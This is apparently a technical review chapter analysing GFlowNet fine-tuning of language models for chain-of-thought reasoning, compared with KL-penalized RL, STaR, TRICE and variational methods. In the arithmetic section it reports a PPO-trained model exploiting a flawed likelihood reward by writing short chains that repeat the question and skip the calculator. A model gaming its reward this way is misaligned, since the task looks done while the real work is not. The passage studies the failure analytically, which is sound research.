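The training target can also differ from the posterior. In the story task, the researchers lowered a "reward temperature" from 1.1 to 0.85 during the first part of training. If this works as in their sentence-continuation task, where the reward is a probability raised to the power $1/T$, the final target was proportional to the joint probability raised to the power 1.18. This would raise the share of the most common of the four apple chains from 49% to 54%. The sharpening would be much stronger for longer texts, whose probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude.

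### The same loss in reinforcement learning

Hu and colleagues call GFlowNets "diversity-seeking reinforcement learning algorithms" and state that, for text, their loss is equivalent to an older one called path consistency. Path consistency comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices spread out. The bonus is the entropy $H(q)$, which is zero if the model always produces the same output and largest if all outputs are equally likely.

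With $\log R$ as the reward and a bonus of exactly one times the entropy, the objective for text is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log R(Z)] + H(q) = \log C - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, R/C\bigr).$$

The total $C$ doesn't depend on the sampler, so the objective is highest when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero, meaning that $q$ equals $R/C$. That is the GFlowNet's target. The one-token example confirms it:

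| Sampler | Average log reward | Entropy | Sum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once half the time | 0.55 | 0.69 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| Stops at once a quarter of the time | 0.82 | 0.56 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Always writes the token | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | infinite |

A pure reward maximizer would choose the last row. With the entropy bonus, the balanced sampler has the highest score, 1.39, which is the logarithm of the total reward of 4.

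*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced path consistency and a learning algorithm based on it. The algorithm trains a policy, which chooses actions, and a value function, which estimates the reward and entropy still to come. It minimizes a squared error over stretches of a path, using fresh samples and a replay buffer. In *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) proved that this error equals the subtrajectory balance loss up to a constant factor, with the value of a state equal to the logarithm of its flow (at an entropy weight of 1). In Hu and colleagues' version, the value of a prefix is therefore $\log R(z_{1:i}\top) - \log q(\top \mid z_{1:i})$, which is computed using the sampler instead of learned separately.

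Deleu and colleagues also compared the methods on three sampling problems, including evolutionary trees and causal networks. Trajectory balance and path consistency performed about equally well, as expected from the proof.

The paper that introduced GFlowNets already established their equivalence with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning for trees, and generating text from left to right forms a tree. It left open the case of molecules, where many routes lead to one object. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) extended the equivalence to that case by adding $\log P_B$ as an extra reward at every step, which cancels the advantage of objects with many routes. For text, the extra reward is $\log 1 = 0$ because only one route leads to each string.

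Tiapkin and colleagues' analysis also weakens the original molecule comparison, in which PPO's best candidates were more alike than the GFlowNet's. They point out that the PPO runs used an entropy weight below 1 and did not correct for multiple routes to the same molecule, so PPO was being trained toward a different distribution from the GFlowNet. When they ran a correctly adjusted reinforcement learning algorithm on a molecule task with the same protein target, it found a larger number of distinct groups of high-reward molecules than any of the GFlowNet losses they tested.

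The loss in Hu and colleagues' paper uses an existing principle that had already been applied to text, since they cite earlier text-generation work that used path consistency. Their contribution is the reward, which they take from a language model's own probabilities so that the distribution being sampled is a posterior over chains.

### KL penalties and Bayes' rule

Developers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning commonly penalize the model for drifting from its original version. The objective is

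$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(Z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $p_0$ the original model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible model under this objective is

$$q^*(Z) \propto p_0(Z)\, e^{r(Z)/\beta}.$$

The original model acts as a prior and the exponentiated reward as a likelihood. They argue that without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, even if the reward is perfect and the search is exhaustive. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the same equivalence and notes that researchers who treat control as inference already knew it.

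For chains of thought, let $p_0$ be the prior $p_{LM}(Z \mid X)$, let the reward be the log-likelihood $\log p_{LM}(Y \mid XZ)$, and set $\beta = 1$. The optimum is then the normalized product of the prior and the likelihood, which is the posterior that Hu and colleagues want. KL-penalized reinforcement learning and their GFlowNet therefore have the same target in this case.

The distribution over chains depends heavily on the penalty strength $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the likelihood is raised to the tenth power, so in the apple problem "The answer is 9." would make up about 86% of samples, compared with 12% at $\beta = 1$. Tuning $\beta$ for accuracy therefore changes the target distribution, whereas the GFlowNet derivation fixes $\beta$ at 1 unless a reward temperature changes it, as in the story task.

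These results affect how to interpret the earlier random-number test, in which GFlowNet training made the model's integers almost uniform while PPO left most of the original skew. A KL penalty wouldn't have helped PPO, because with equal rewards its optimum is the original model restricted to valid integers, or close to it, and that distribution has the same skew. An entropy bonus would instead make the uniform distribution the optimum. The test clearly shows that maximizing a reward differs from matching a distribution, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't match one.

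Bengio, a co-author of Hu and colleagues' paper, later helped make a similar correction. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025), which he wrote with Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, showed that a GFlowNet loss designed for fine-tuning was equivalent to an existing off-policy method with a KL penalty. They also revisited an example from the paper that had proposed the loss and found that KL-regularized methods performed comparably to it, contrary to what that paper had reported.

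### What still differs in practice

Two methods with the same optimum may not reach it equally well. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* emphasizes that the usual on-policy way of optimizing the KL-penalized objective needs fresh samples after every update, while trajectory balance can use chains that other machines generated earlier. This flexibility comes from the squared loss, and path consistency has it too. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) describes a squared loss whose average gradient equals that of the KL divergence when the samples come from the model, and which still works when they come from another source. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* derives an equivalence between a KL-regularized policy gradient and a squared loss over whole texts, so the two families of methods are getting hard to distinguish.

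The choice of training data also affects which chains go missing. Tiapkin and colleagues note that when the sampler supplies all the training chains, trajectory balance has the same average gradient, up to a factor of two, as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, R/C)$. This divergence averages over the chains the sampler writes, so it penalizes a missing chain only mildly. The sampler that produced only two of the four apple chains would have a divergence of about 0.48. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes this criticism of FlowRL, a later method inspired by GFlowNets, and describes it as still prone to settling on a few solutions. A GFlowNet loss alone does not prevent this. The replay buffer and the flattened copy of the sampler can help, but only if they supply the missing chains.

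In practice, the KL penalty may matter less than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which accepts the Bayesian reading, reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis of planning tasks, finds a clearer effect. Output diversity keeps falling during policy gradient training unless the penalty is used. The penalty helps a capable original model keep some of its diversity but lowers its training accuracy, and it may cause a weak one to learn less.

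Hu and colleagues' main reinforcement learning baseline is PPO, which they describe as reward-maximizing. Its poor results on their arithmetic task are therefore evidence against maximizing that reward, but much weaker evidence against reinforcement learning that aims at the same posterior as the GFlowNet.

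## The first reasoning experiments, and what the reward rewarded

Hu and colleagues ran both of their reasoning experiments on GPT-J, the model from their random-number test. GPT-J dates from 2021, and both tasks are easy for current models. The results still matter because they are the original evidence for the method, and the paper's appendix has enough detail to check what the scoring model rewarded.

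### Classifying movie reviews

The SUBJ dataset contains short texts from movie reviews, labeled "objective" if they report facts about the movie and "subjective" if they give the reviewer's opinion. Without any examples, GPT-J got 51.7% right, which is close to chance. Hu and colleagues suspected that the task was hard because it needs a hidden step, a reason for the label. They left a slot for that reason in the prompt: "This review is [chain], so it is [label]." Each chain could be at most five tokens long, and the final answer was a majority vote over ten chains.

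The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, in percent.

| Method | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with the labeled examples | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet training | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet, then supervised fine-tuning | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |

In their introduction, Hu and colleagues claim a gain of 10.9 points over supervised fine-tuning with ten labels (75.2 versus 64.3). That gain includes the effect of an extra supervised step, their single round of EM. GFlowNet training alone gained 7.1 points with ten labels and 12 points with 20, but had no advantage with 50.

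The supervised baseline also differed in more than its training method, since it predicted the label directly from the review, with no chain and no vote. Hu and colleagues don't report how an untrained GPT-J would have done with the same slot and vote, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from having a chain at all.

Much of the gain depended on the chains in the replay buffer at the start of training. Hu and colleagues got these by "inverse-prompting" GPT-J, presumably by showing it the label and asking for a reason. This took little effort because the model wrote the chains itself. Without them, accuracy with 20 labels fell from 81.1% to 68.7%, no better than supervised fine-tuning. With ten labels it fell from 71.4% to 64.7%, and results varied much more between runs. Removing the vote as well lowered the 20-label result to 65.9%.

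Training took a lot of computation. Each step used eight reviews and 64 chains per review. Hu and colleagues describe 1,000 steps, or about half a million chains, to learn from as few as ten labels. (Their table of settings lists 100 steps, but that can't be right if they lowered the reward temperature over the first 150.) In their conference slides, they list being slower than supervised fine-tuning as a limitation.

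These were the most common chains on the test set after training with 50 labels. Each one completes "This review is".

| Objective reviews | Share | Subjective reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| about a factual event | 11.45% | about a movie review | 26.21% |
| describing a factual event | 10.23% | about the movie experience | 26.17% |
| based on a factual statement | 9.47% | about the movie | 7.60% |
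| about a historical event | 8.77% | describing a movie review | 3.44% |
| about a movie review | 7.41% | about the movie review | 2.31% |
| based on facts | 5.64% | based on a fictional story | 2.30% |
| about a factual statement | 4.61% | describing the movie experience | 2.01% |

Two phrases make up more than half of the chains for subjective reviews. One of them, "about a movie review", also appears in chains for the objective class and is hardly a reason for either label. But the chains were limited to five tokens, which left little room for reasons.

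### Arithmetic with a calculator

The other task was adding and subtracting small whole numbers. GPT-J had a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. For 9 + 4 − 8, the sampler writes "9 + 4 =" and the calculator fills in 13, then the sampler writes "13 − 8 =" and the calculator fills in 5. Since the calculator does the sums, the model has to copy the right numbers and signs in a workable order.

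Training problems had three or four numbers. Problems with five tested whether the method generalized to longer ones. Accuracy is again in percent.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 20 worked examples | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet training | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

These gaps are large, although the five-number result varied between runs, with a reported spread of 9.1 points. Hu and colleagues report a 63% improvement over "supervised fine-tuning and PPO". That figure matches the average gap to PPO on the three- and four-number problems. The average gap to supervised fine-tuning on the same problems is about 39 points.

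The methods also learned from different data. Supervised fine-tuning needs worked solutions, which only 50 training problems had. The GFlowNet used those 50 and another 1,000 problems with answers but no working. The method is meant to learn from answers alone, but simpler methods can do this too, such as sampling many chains and fine-tuning on those that reach the right answer. Hu and colleagues did not include such a baseline.

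The paper presents the arithmetic results as evidence that modeling the full diversity of the posterior helps a model generalize. The test settings make this doubtful. Each test answer combined ten chains sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60–40 preference between two tokens into roughly 98–2. The ten chains would usually be almost identical, so a vote among different lines of reasoning can't explain much of the result. Diversity may still have helped during training, but the paper does not test that separately.

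### Fifty worked solutions

To see how much the 50 worked solutions in the replay buffer mattered, Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer of them:

| Length of problem | No worked solutions | 10 solutions | 25 solutions | 50 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 numbers | 22.6 | 58.6 | 48.8 | 95.2 |
| 4 numbers | 5.8 | 52.3 | 56.8 | 75.4 |
| 5 numbers | 3.4 | 20.2 | 24.6 | 40.7 |

Without the 50 seed solutions, the GFlowNet did worse than PPO at every length, and worse than putting 20 worked examples in the prompt. Hu and colleagues don't mention giving PPO any of these solutions, so the GFlowNet without them may be the fairer comparison.

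Still, the GFlowNet did more than imitate its seeds. With only ten of them, it solved 52.3% of the four-number problems, compared with 19.6% for supervised fine-tuning. It must have learned something from the answers or the reward beyond what it learned from the worked solutions. It is hard to say how much, because Hu and colleagues give no spread for these runs, and accuracy on three-number problems fell by almost ten points when the number of seeds rose from 10 to 25, which suggests a lot of noise.

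The paper attributes the poor result without seeds to good chains being too hard to find by chance. This is plausible, but the unseeded sampler may instead have found bad chains that had high rewards.

### When the invalid chain scores higher

A posterior over chains is only useful if the scoring model gives good chains more probability than bad ones. GPT-J often didn't. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes assigned very high likelihood to incorrect working, and they tried to correct this by putting three worked problems in front of the question whenever they computed the reward:

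$$R(Z) = p_{LM}(XZY \mid X_1Z_1Y_1,\, X_2Z_2Y_2,\, X_3Z_3Y_3).$$

When its prompt contains three solutions in the same format, a language model assigns that format a higher probability and is more likely to continue with an answer that agrees with the last calculation. The sampler received only the new question, but its target was the posterior of GPT-J prompted with three worked problems, so training moved some of the prompt's effect into the sampler's weights. Hu and colleagues say that this improved the calibration "to some extent".

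The paper shows what went wrong with PPO by printing three chains from the PPO-trained model next to valid ones, with the logarithm of each reward. The last column, which is not in the paper, converts the difference between the logarithms into a ratio of rewards.

| Problem | PPO's chain | Valid chain | log R, PPO's chain | log R, valid chain | Ratio of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 | 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 | 8 + 7 = 15, 15 + 2 = 17, 17 + 7 = 24 | −2.39 | −11.72 | 11,000 |
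| 7 − 5 + 8 − 0 − 6 | 7 − 5 + | 7 − 5 = 2, 2 + 8 = 10, 10 − 0 = 10, 10 − 6 = 4 | −1.22 | −7.99 | 870 |
| 1 − 9 + 8 | 1 − 9 − 8 | 1 − 9 = −8, −8 + 8 = 0 | −13.17 | −27.75 | 2.1 million |

(In the conference slides, the last problem is 1 − 9 − 8, with the same two log rewards. That version fits better, because PPO's chain then just repeats the question, as Hu and colleagues say its chains did.)

None of PPO's chains uses the calculator. They get high rewards because they are short and repetitive. Each extra token tends to lower a text's probability, and a language model assigns higher probability to text that repeats what came before it.

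According to Hu and colleagues, PPO collapsed onto chains like these, while the GFlowNet was robust to the bad reward because it matched the entire distribution. This argument works when the reward is slightly wrong. If a bad chain has twice the reward of a good one, a maximizer never writes the good one, but a perfect GFlowNet writes it a third of the time. The argument fails here because "8 + 7 + 2 + 7" has about 11,000 times the reward of the valid chain. An exact sampler would write it about 11,000 times as often, and this problem has far too few other valid chains to make up the difference.

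The target may have been even more lopsided, because Hu and colleagues lowered the reward temperature from 1.1 to 0.5 on this task. If the printed values don't already include that temperature, and the temperature works as it does in their sentence-continuation task, the final target used the square of the reward and the ratio would be about 127 million.

An invalid chain can still come before a correct answer, so these ratios don't translate directly into accuracy. The printed values are also a little strange. If −1.22 is the log-probability of the chain and answer together, GPT-J gave the correct answer a probability of at least 29% after reading only "7 − 5 +", yet the same model solved only 5.4% of five-number problems with three worked examples in its prompt. The cause could be some rescaling that the appendix doesn't describe, which can be checked in the training code in GFNOrg's public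 repositories. But if log R is the logarithm of the reward used in training, an exact sampler must sample chains in the ratios given by the table, however the values were calculated.

### Why the trained sampler wrote valid chains anyway

The GFlowNet solved three-quarters of the four-number problems, so on problems like these it was probably far from its target distribution. Hu and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their numbers. If so, the GFlowNet's accuracy came partly from failing to match the distribution it was trained to sample from.

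The seed chains are the most likely reason. They gave the sampler valid chains to learn from at the start, and the loss corrects only chains that appear in a training batch. The invalid chain "8 + 7 + 2 + 7" first differs from the valid one at the fourth symbol, where it has a plus sign instead of an equals sign, so comparisons between prefixes of the valid chain don't involve it. In the apple problem, a sampler could miss a valid chain and still have a low loss. Here it could miss an invalid chain in the same way, so poor exploration would improve its accuracy.

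Training may also have ended too early. It ran for 1,000 steps, and Hu and colleagues do not report how closely the sampler matched its target. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) provides independent evidence that GFlowNet training can miss its target. It describes samplers whose outputs became nearly identical, or systematically too short or too long, and attributes these failures to a learning signal that arrives only at the end of generation and a replay buffer that becomes less varied over time.

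The limits on output probably contributed less. All methods could write only numbers and operators, and the GFlowNet's chains also had to contain at least five tokens. That minimum may have ruled out "7 − 5 +" but not a full copy of a four-number problem. Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 would have removed occasional bad chains at test time, but it would have made bad chains more common if they were already the sampler's usual output.

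PPO's settings point the same way. Hu and colleagues ran it with an adaptive KL penalty that started at 0.2, so it was not a pure maximizer. If its reward was log R and the penalty had stayed there, the optimum would be

$$q^*(Z) \propto p_0(Z)\,R(Z)^{5},$$

where $p_0$ is the original model. That target and the GFlowNet's both favor the invalid chain by a wide margin. PPO ended up there and the GFlowNet didn't, so the difference probably lies in how the two got their training chains, more than in maximizing versus matching.

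Several small experiments could test this reading. One would compute the trained sampler's own probability for both chains in each row of the table. Another would examine what the unseeded sampler wrote. Repeated questions would suggest that the reward was the problem, while random strings would support the paper's explanation that good chains are hard to find. A third would start PPO from a model fine-tuned on the 50 solutions and measure how long it keeps writing valid chains.

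The seeded sampler still made mistakes, and Hu and colleagues sort them into three kinds: leaving out a number in longer problems, copying the wrong number, and copying the wrong sign. Their examples all have five numbers:

| Problem | Sampler's chain | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 3 + 4 − 9 + 9 | 7 + 3 = 10, 10 − 9 = 1, 1 + 4 = 5 | 14 |
| 8 + 5 − 1 − 4 + 5 | 8 + 5 = 13, 13 − 1 = 12, 12 + 4 = 16, 16 − 4 = 12 | 13 |
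| 0 + 5 − 6 − 1 − 6 | 0 + 5 = 5, 5 − 6 = −1, −1 − 6 = −7, −7 + 1 = −6 | −8 |

The calculator does the arithmetic, so every sum is right. Hu and colleagues suggest the scoring model rewards chains with such small slips as highly as correct ones, so the sampler writes them too. They expect a better and perhaps larger scoring model to help. That may be true, but it assumes the sampler follows the reward closely, and a sampler that did would mostly repeat the question.

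### Filling in a story

The scoring model also had to be fixed for the story task, in which the sampler sees the ending of a five-sentence story and writes the fourth sentence. None of the pretrained models that Hu and colleagues tried gave plausible stories a high likelihood, so they first fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the whole training set of stories and used the result as the scoring model. They then trained the sampler on 900 stories and tested it on 100 others.

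The GFlowNet-tuned model's sentences were closer to the originals than those of the baselines. They scored 0.184 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, against 0.094 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.081 for prompting. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the stories from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.4 for the GFlowNet-tuned model, 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning and 2.4 for prompting. The original stories got 4.3.

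The ratings may exaggerate the GFlowNet's advantage in coherence, since some of it could come from finishing sentences within the 25-token limit. Many of the printed baseline sentences break off, while most of the GFlowNet's are complete. Hu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to lower the score for grammatical errors, and their only example of a story scoring 1 contained a garbled, unfinished sentence that also appears among the supervised model's printed outputs. The GFlowNet's complete sentences did not always make sense. For a story about a beer bottle that bursts in a freezer, one of its suggestions was "He stepped down from the freezer".

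The sentence-continuation experiment had no hidden step. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to write likely next sentences. At low temperatures, the best of eight samples was more probable than the best sentence from diverse beam search, which searches for several likely but different continuations at once. When the search had five times as much computation, its best sentence was about as probable as the GFlowNet's, but the GFlowNet's samples were more varied. High probability again sometimes favored short sentences, such as "Please share." after a prompt about a fundraising campaign.

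### Replications

No independent group appears to have published a rerun of either reasoning task. The closest work is Miller's 2024 master's thesis, *Diversity Seeking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which applied the method to the GSM8K word problems with Mistral-7B and no calculator. Miller trained on only 16 problems and put a worked solution to each in the replay buffer. He reports better accuracy and more varied chains than the original model, but his accuracy table has no PPO or supervised baseline, so it can't be used to test the claim that matching a distribution protects against a bad reward. He found the buffer crucial because without it the model sometimes had difficulty producing even the right format.

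Some of the original team continued with the story task instead. In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Diffusion Models for Vision, Language, and Control*, Venkatraman and colleagues (2024) filled gaps in text with a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several steps rather than writing it from left to right.

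## Other ways to sample or approximate the same posterior

Hu and colleagues' experiments left out a simple baseline, fine-tuning on sampled chains that reach the right answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had described that method in *STaR* a year and a half earlier, using the same base model, GPT-J.

### Keeping the chains that reach the answer

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) needs questions with answers and about ten worked examples for the prompt. Each round has four steps:

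1. The model writes a chain and an answer for every training question.
2. A program keeps each chain whose answer is correct.
3. For the remaining questions, the model tries again with the correct answer in its prompt as a hint. If the new chain ends in that answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint, as though the model had needed none.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on all the kept chains, and that copy writes the chains for the next round.

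On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J reached 72.5% when trained with STaR and 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, reached 73.0% with direct fine-tuning. On the GSM8K word problems, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct fine-tuning.

The filtering resembles rejection sampling, which draws candidates at random and discards those that fail a test. With right-or-wrong scoring, the posterior is the prior restricted to correct chains. If the model drew its chains at random from the prior, the chains kept after filtering would be exact samples from the posterior.

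STaR uses greedy decoding instead of random sampling. It always takes the most probable next token, so it produces one chain per question. In the apple problem, this might give the chain with the highest prior, "There are 23 apples and 6 more." That chain's answer is 29, so the question counts as a failure, even though half of the model's random samples would pass the test. The hinted attempt might then produce "23 − 20 leaves 3, then 6 more", in which case the equally valid "Down 20 and up 6 is down 14" never enters the training data.

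Zelikman and colleagues gave up this diversity because when they sampled at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, more chains reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and training on those chains produced worse models.

Hard questions also tend to drop out. The final GSM8K model had learned from only 28.7% of the training questions, because the others never yielded a usable chain. As Phan and colleagues point out, greedy decoding is not the only cause. STaR approximates a method that maximizes the probability of a correct answer, and the gradient of that probability is

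$$\nabla p(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X)\, \nabla \log p(Y \mid X).$$

Compared with maximizing the log-probability, this multiplies each question's influence by the model's current success rate on it. A question the model solves nine times in ten gets 900 times the weight of one it solves once in a thousand.

Zelikman and colleagues added the hints to fill this gap. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32%, and on CommonsenseQA the hints raised final accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, hints produced chains for only 0.5% of the questions. Hinted chains also follow a different distribution from unhinted ones, and STaR doesn't reweight them to correct for this.

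Later methods modified this approach. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), V-STaR also uses the wrong solutions, by training a verifier alongside the model, and Quiet-STaR trains a model to write short internal thoughts as it predicts ordinary text. By 2025, much of the work on reasoning used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program still checks the final answer but the model keeps learning from fresh samples.

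### Remembering one chain per question

TRICE (Phan et al., 2023) also checks only whether the answer is right, but it maximizes the average of $\log p(Y \mid X)$, so easy questions get no extra weight. However, it then needs a posterior sample for every question in a training batch, even those the model almost never solves.

TRICE keeps one chain per question in memory. At each step, the current model generates a new chain from the question alone. If the new chain is correct, it replaces the stored one. The model then trains on whichever correct chain is in memory.

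This is a form of MCMC. For a likelihood that can take any value, the sampler accepts a new chain with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(Y \mid X Z_{\text{new}})}{p(Y \mid X Z_{\text{old}})}\right\}.$$

The prior doesn't appear in the acceptance ratio because the proposals already come from it. With the original likelihoods for the apple problem, the sampler would always accept a move from "There are 23 apples and 6 more." (0.10) to "23 − 20 leaves 3, then 6 more." (0.60), but would accept the reverse move only one time in six. With right-or-wrong scoring, the ratio is 1 for a correct proposal and 0 for an incorrect one, which gives TRICE's replacement rule.

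The drawback is that stored chains for hard questions become outdated. If the model solves a question once in a thousand attempts, the same chain stays stored for about a thousand visits to that question. The model changes during that time, so the chain is a sample from an older model's posterior. Phan and colleagues expect this bias to shrink as accuracy rises and the learning rate falls.

They also reduce the noise in training with a control variate, a quantity that averages zero and cancels some of the random variation when subtracted. The update becomes

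$$\nabla \log p(Z_{\text{memory}} \mid X) - \beta\, \nabla \log p(Z_{\text{new}} \mid X).$$

The subtracted term averages zero because the probabilities of all chains sum to one. Phan and colleagues set $\beta$ to the model's success rate on the other questions in the batch, so an accurate model learns mainly from the questions it still gets wrong. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.9. If the new chain is correct, it is also the chain in memory, so the update shrinks to a tenth. If the new chain is wrong, training raises the stored chain's probability at full strength and lowers the wrong chain's at nine-tenths.

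Phan and colleagues tested the methods on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They tuned a sequence of vectors placed in front of the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, most with 150 training questions each. Accuracy is in percent.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning for direct answers, no chain | 70.4 | 19.4 |
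| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling, four chains per question | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE without the control variate | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| TRICE, starting from supplied worked examples | 76.7 | 77.7 |

STaR did worse than direct answering on BIG-Bench Hard. Phan and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized its chains. On 19 of the 27 tasks, its final training loss for a whole chain was below 0.01, so it would reproduce the stored text with a probability of about 99%. Greedy decoding would then return the same chains in the next round.

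On GSM8K, rejection sampling scored 77.9% and TRICE 74.7%, although Phan and colleagues write that TRICE outperformed rejection sampling. The starting prompt may explain part of the gap, since TRICE reached 77.7% when it started from a prompt with worked examples from the training set. Even so, rejection sampling, which draws four new chains, did at least as well on GSM8K as TRICE, which keeps one chain in memory.

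TRICE's starting examples mattered far more on some tasks than on others. On multi-step arithmetic, it scored 2% when it began with chains the model wrote and 59% when it began with the benchmark's own worked examples.

### Why TRICE has no second network

A network that sees both the question and the answer could propose better chains than one that sees only the question. Phan and colleagues considered training such a network, which they call a guide. They decided against variational inference, which usually trains one, because it is difficult when the latent variable is discrete, as text is. They did try reweighted wake-sleep, which gives each chain from the guide the weight

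$$w \propto \frac{p(Z, Y \mid X)}{q(Z \mid X, Y)}$$

and trains both networks to favor chains with high weights.

In some runs, the chains shrank until they were empty. The weight of a correct chain is the product of one ratio per token. Most of these ratios are slightly below 1, and the large values that balance them rarely appear in a small sample. If a typical ratio is 0.95, a 10-token chain gets a weight of about 0.60 and a 100-token chain about 0.006, so the short chain counts about a hundred times as much regardless of its quality.

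Careful tuning sometimes prevented the shrinking, but then the guide copied the question-only model's reasoning and pasted in the correct answer at the end. In one run, the two networks' distributions differed by about 0.61 nats over the reasoning and 42.5 nats over the final answer. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.)

### A lower bound on the answer's probability

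Variational inference replaces the sum over all chains with a quantity that a program can estimate from samples. Take any sampler $q(Z)$ that can write every chain, and multiply and divide each term of the sum by $q(Z)$:

$$\log p(Y \mid X) = \log \sum_Z q(Z)\, \frac{p(Z \mid X)\, p(Y \mid XZ)}{q(Z)}.$$

The sum is now an average over chains from $q$. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality, so

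$$\log p(Y \mid X) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(Y \mid XZ)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(Z)\,\|\,p(Z \mid X)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is called the evidence lower bound. It is high when the sampler's chains make the answer likely and its distribution stays close to the prior. The gap between the two sides is $\mathrm{KL}(q(Z)\,\|\,p(Z \mid X,Y))$, so the bound becomes an equality when the sampler matches the posterior.

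For a fixed model, this is the KL-penalized reinforcement learning objective from earlier, with the log-likelihood as reward and a penalty strength of 1, so it has the same optimum as the GFlowNet.

In the apple problem, $\log p(Y \mid X)$ is $\log 0.365$, about −1.01. A sampler equal to the posterior gives a bound of −1.01, and one equal to the prior gives −1.39. Drawing several chains and averaging their likelihoods before taking the logarithm also tightens the bound. Two chains from the prior give −1.20, and four give −1.09.

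### Samplers that see only the question

*Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses one network as both sampler and scorer. Its method, LaTRO, samples 16 chains per question without showing the network the answer, then computes the probability the network gives the correct answer after each chain. Training makes a chain more likely if it scores above the average of the other 15, and also trains the network to give the correct answer after the chains it sampled. A frozen copy of the original model serves as the prior.

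These are the GSM8K accuracies with greedy decoding, in percent:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on the dataset's solutions | LaTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 72.9 | 75.8 | 87.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 57.2 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8 | 73.2 | 80.1 |

The first column shows how much small models had improved since 2022, when GPT-J scored 3.1% with a chain-of-thought prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice reasoning test, LaTRO gained only about one point over the original models. Chen and colleagues selected the version of each trained model with the best test accuracy, which probably inflates the scores of both LaTRO and the fine-tuned baseline. They did not compare LaTRO with reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards.

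LaTRO's optimum also differs from the posterior. Chen and colleagues set the KL penalty to 0.05 on GSM8K, so for a fixed scorer the target is the prior times the likelihood raised to the twentieth power. In the apple problem, "The answer is 9." would make up 99.7% of samples. LaTRO cuts each chain off where a phrase such as "The answer is" begins, which rules out that chain but not one that gives the number in other words. The scorer also changes during training because the same weights generate and score the chains, so the reward can rise when the network gives the answer a higher probability, even if the chains stay the same.

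*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) introduces JEPO, a method for training on data that no program can check, such as mathematical proofs. JEPO also samples chains of thought from the question alone. It uses the current model as both the sampler and the prior, so the KL term in the bound is zero and only the average log-likelihood of the reference answer remains. In practice, Tang, Wang and colleagues add back a weak penalty for diverging from the original model.

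Training changes JEPO's prior, so JEPO doesn't target a fixed posterior. Without the penalty, a model that can represent any distribution would put all its probability on the chain with the highest likelihood, as repeated EM rounds do in the apple problem.

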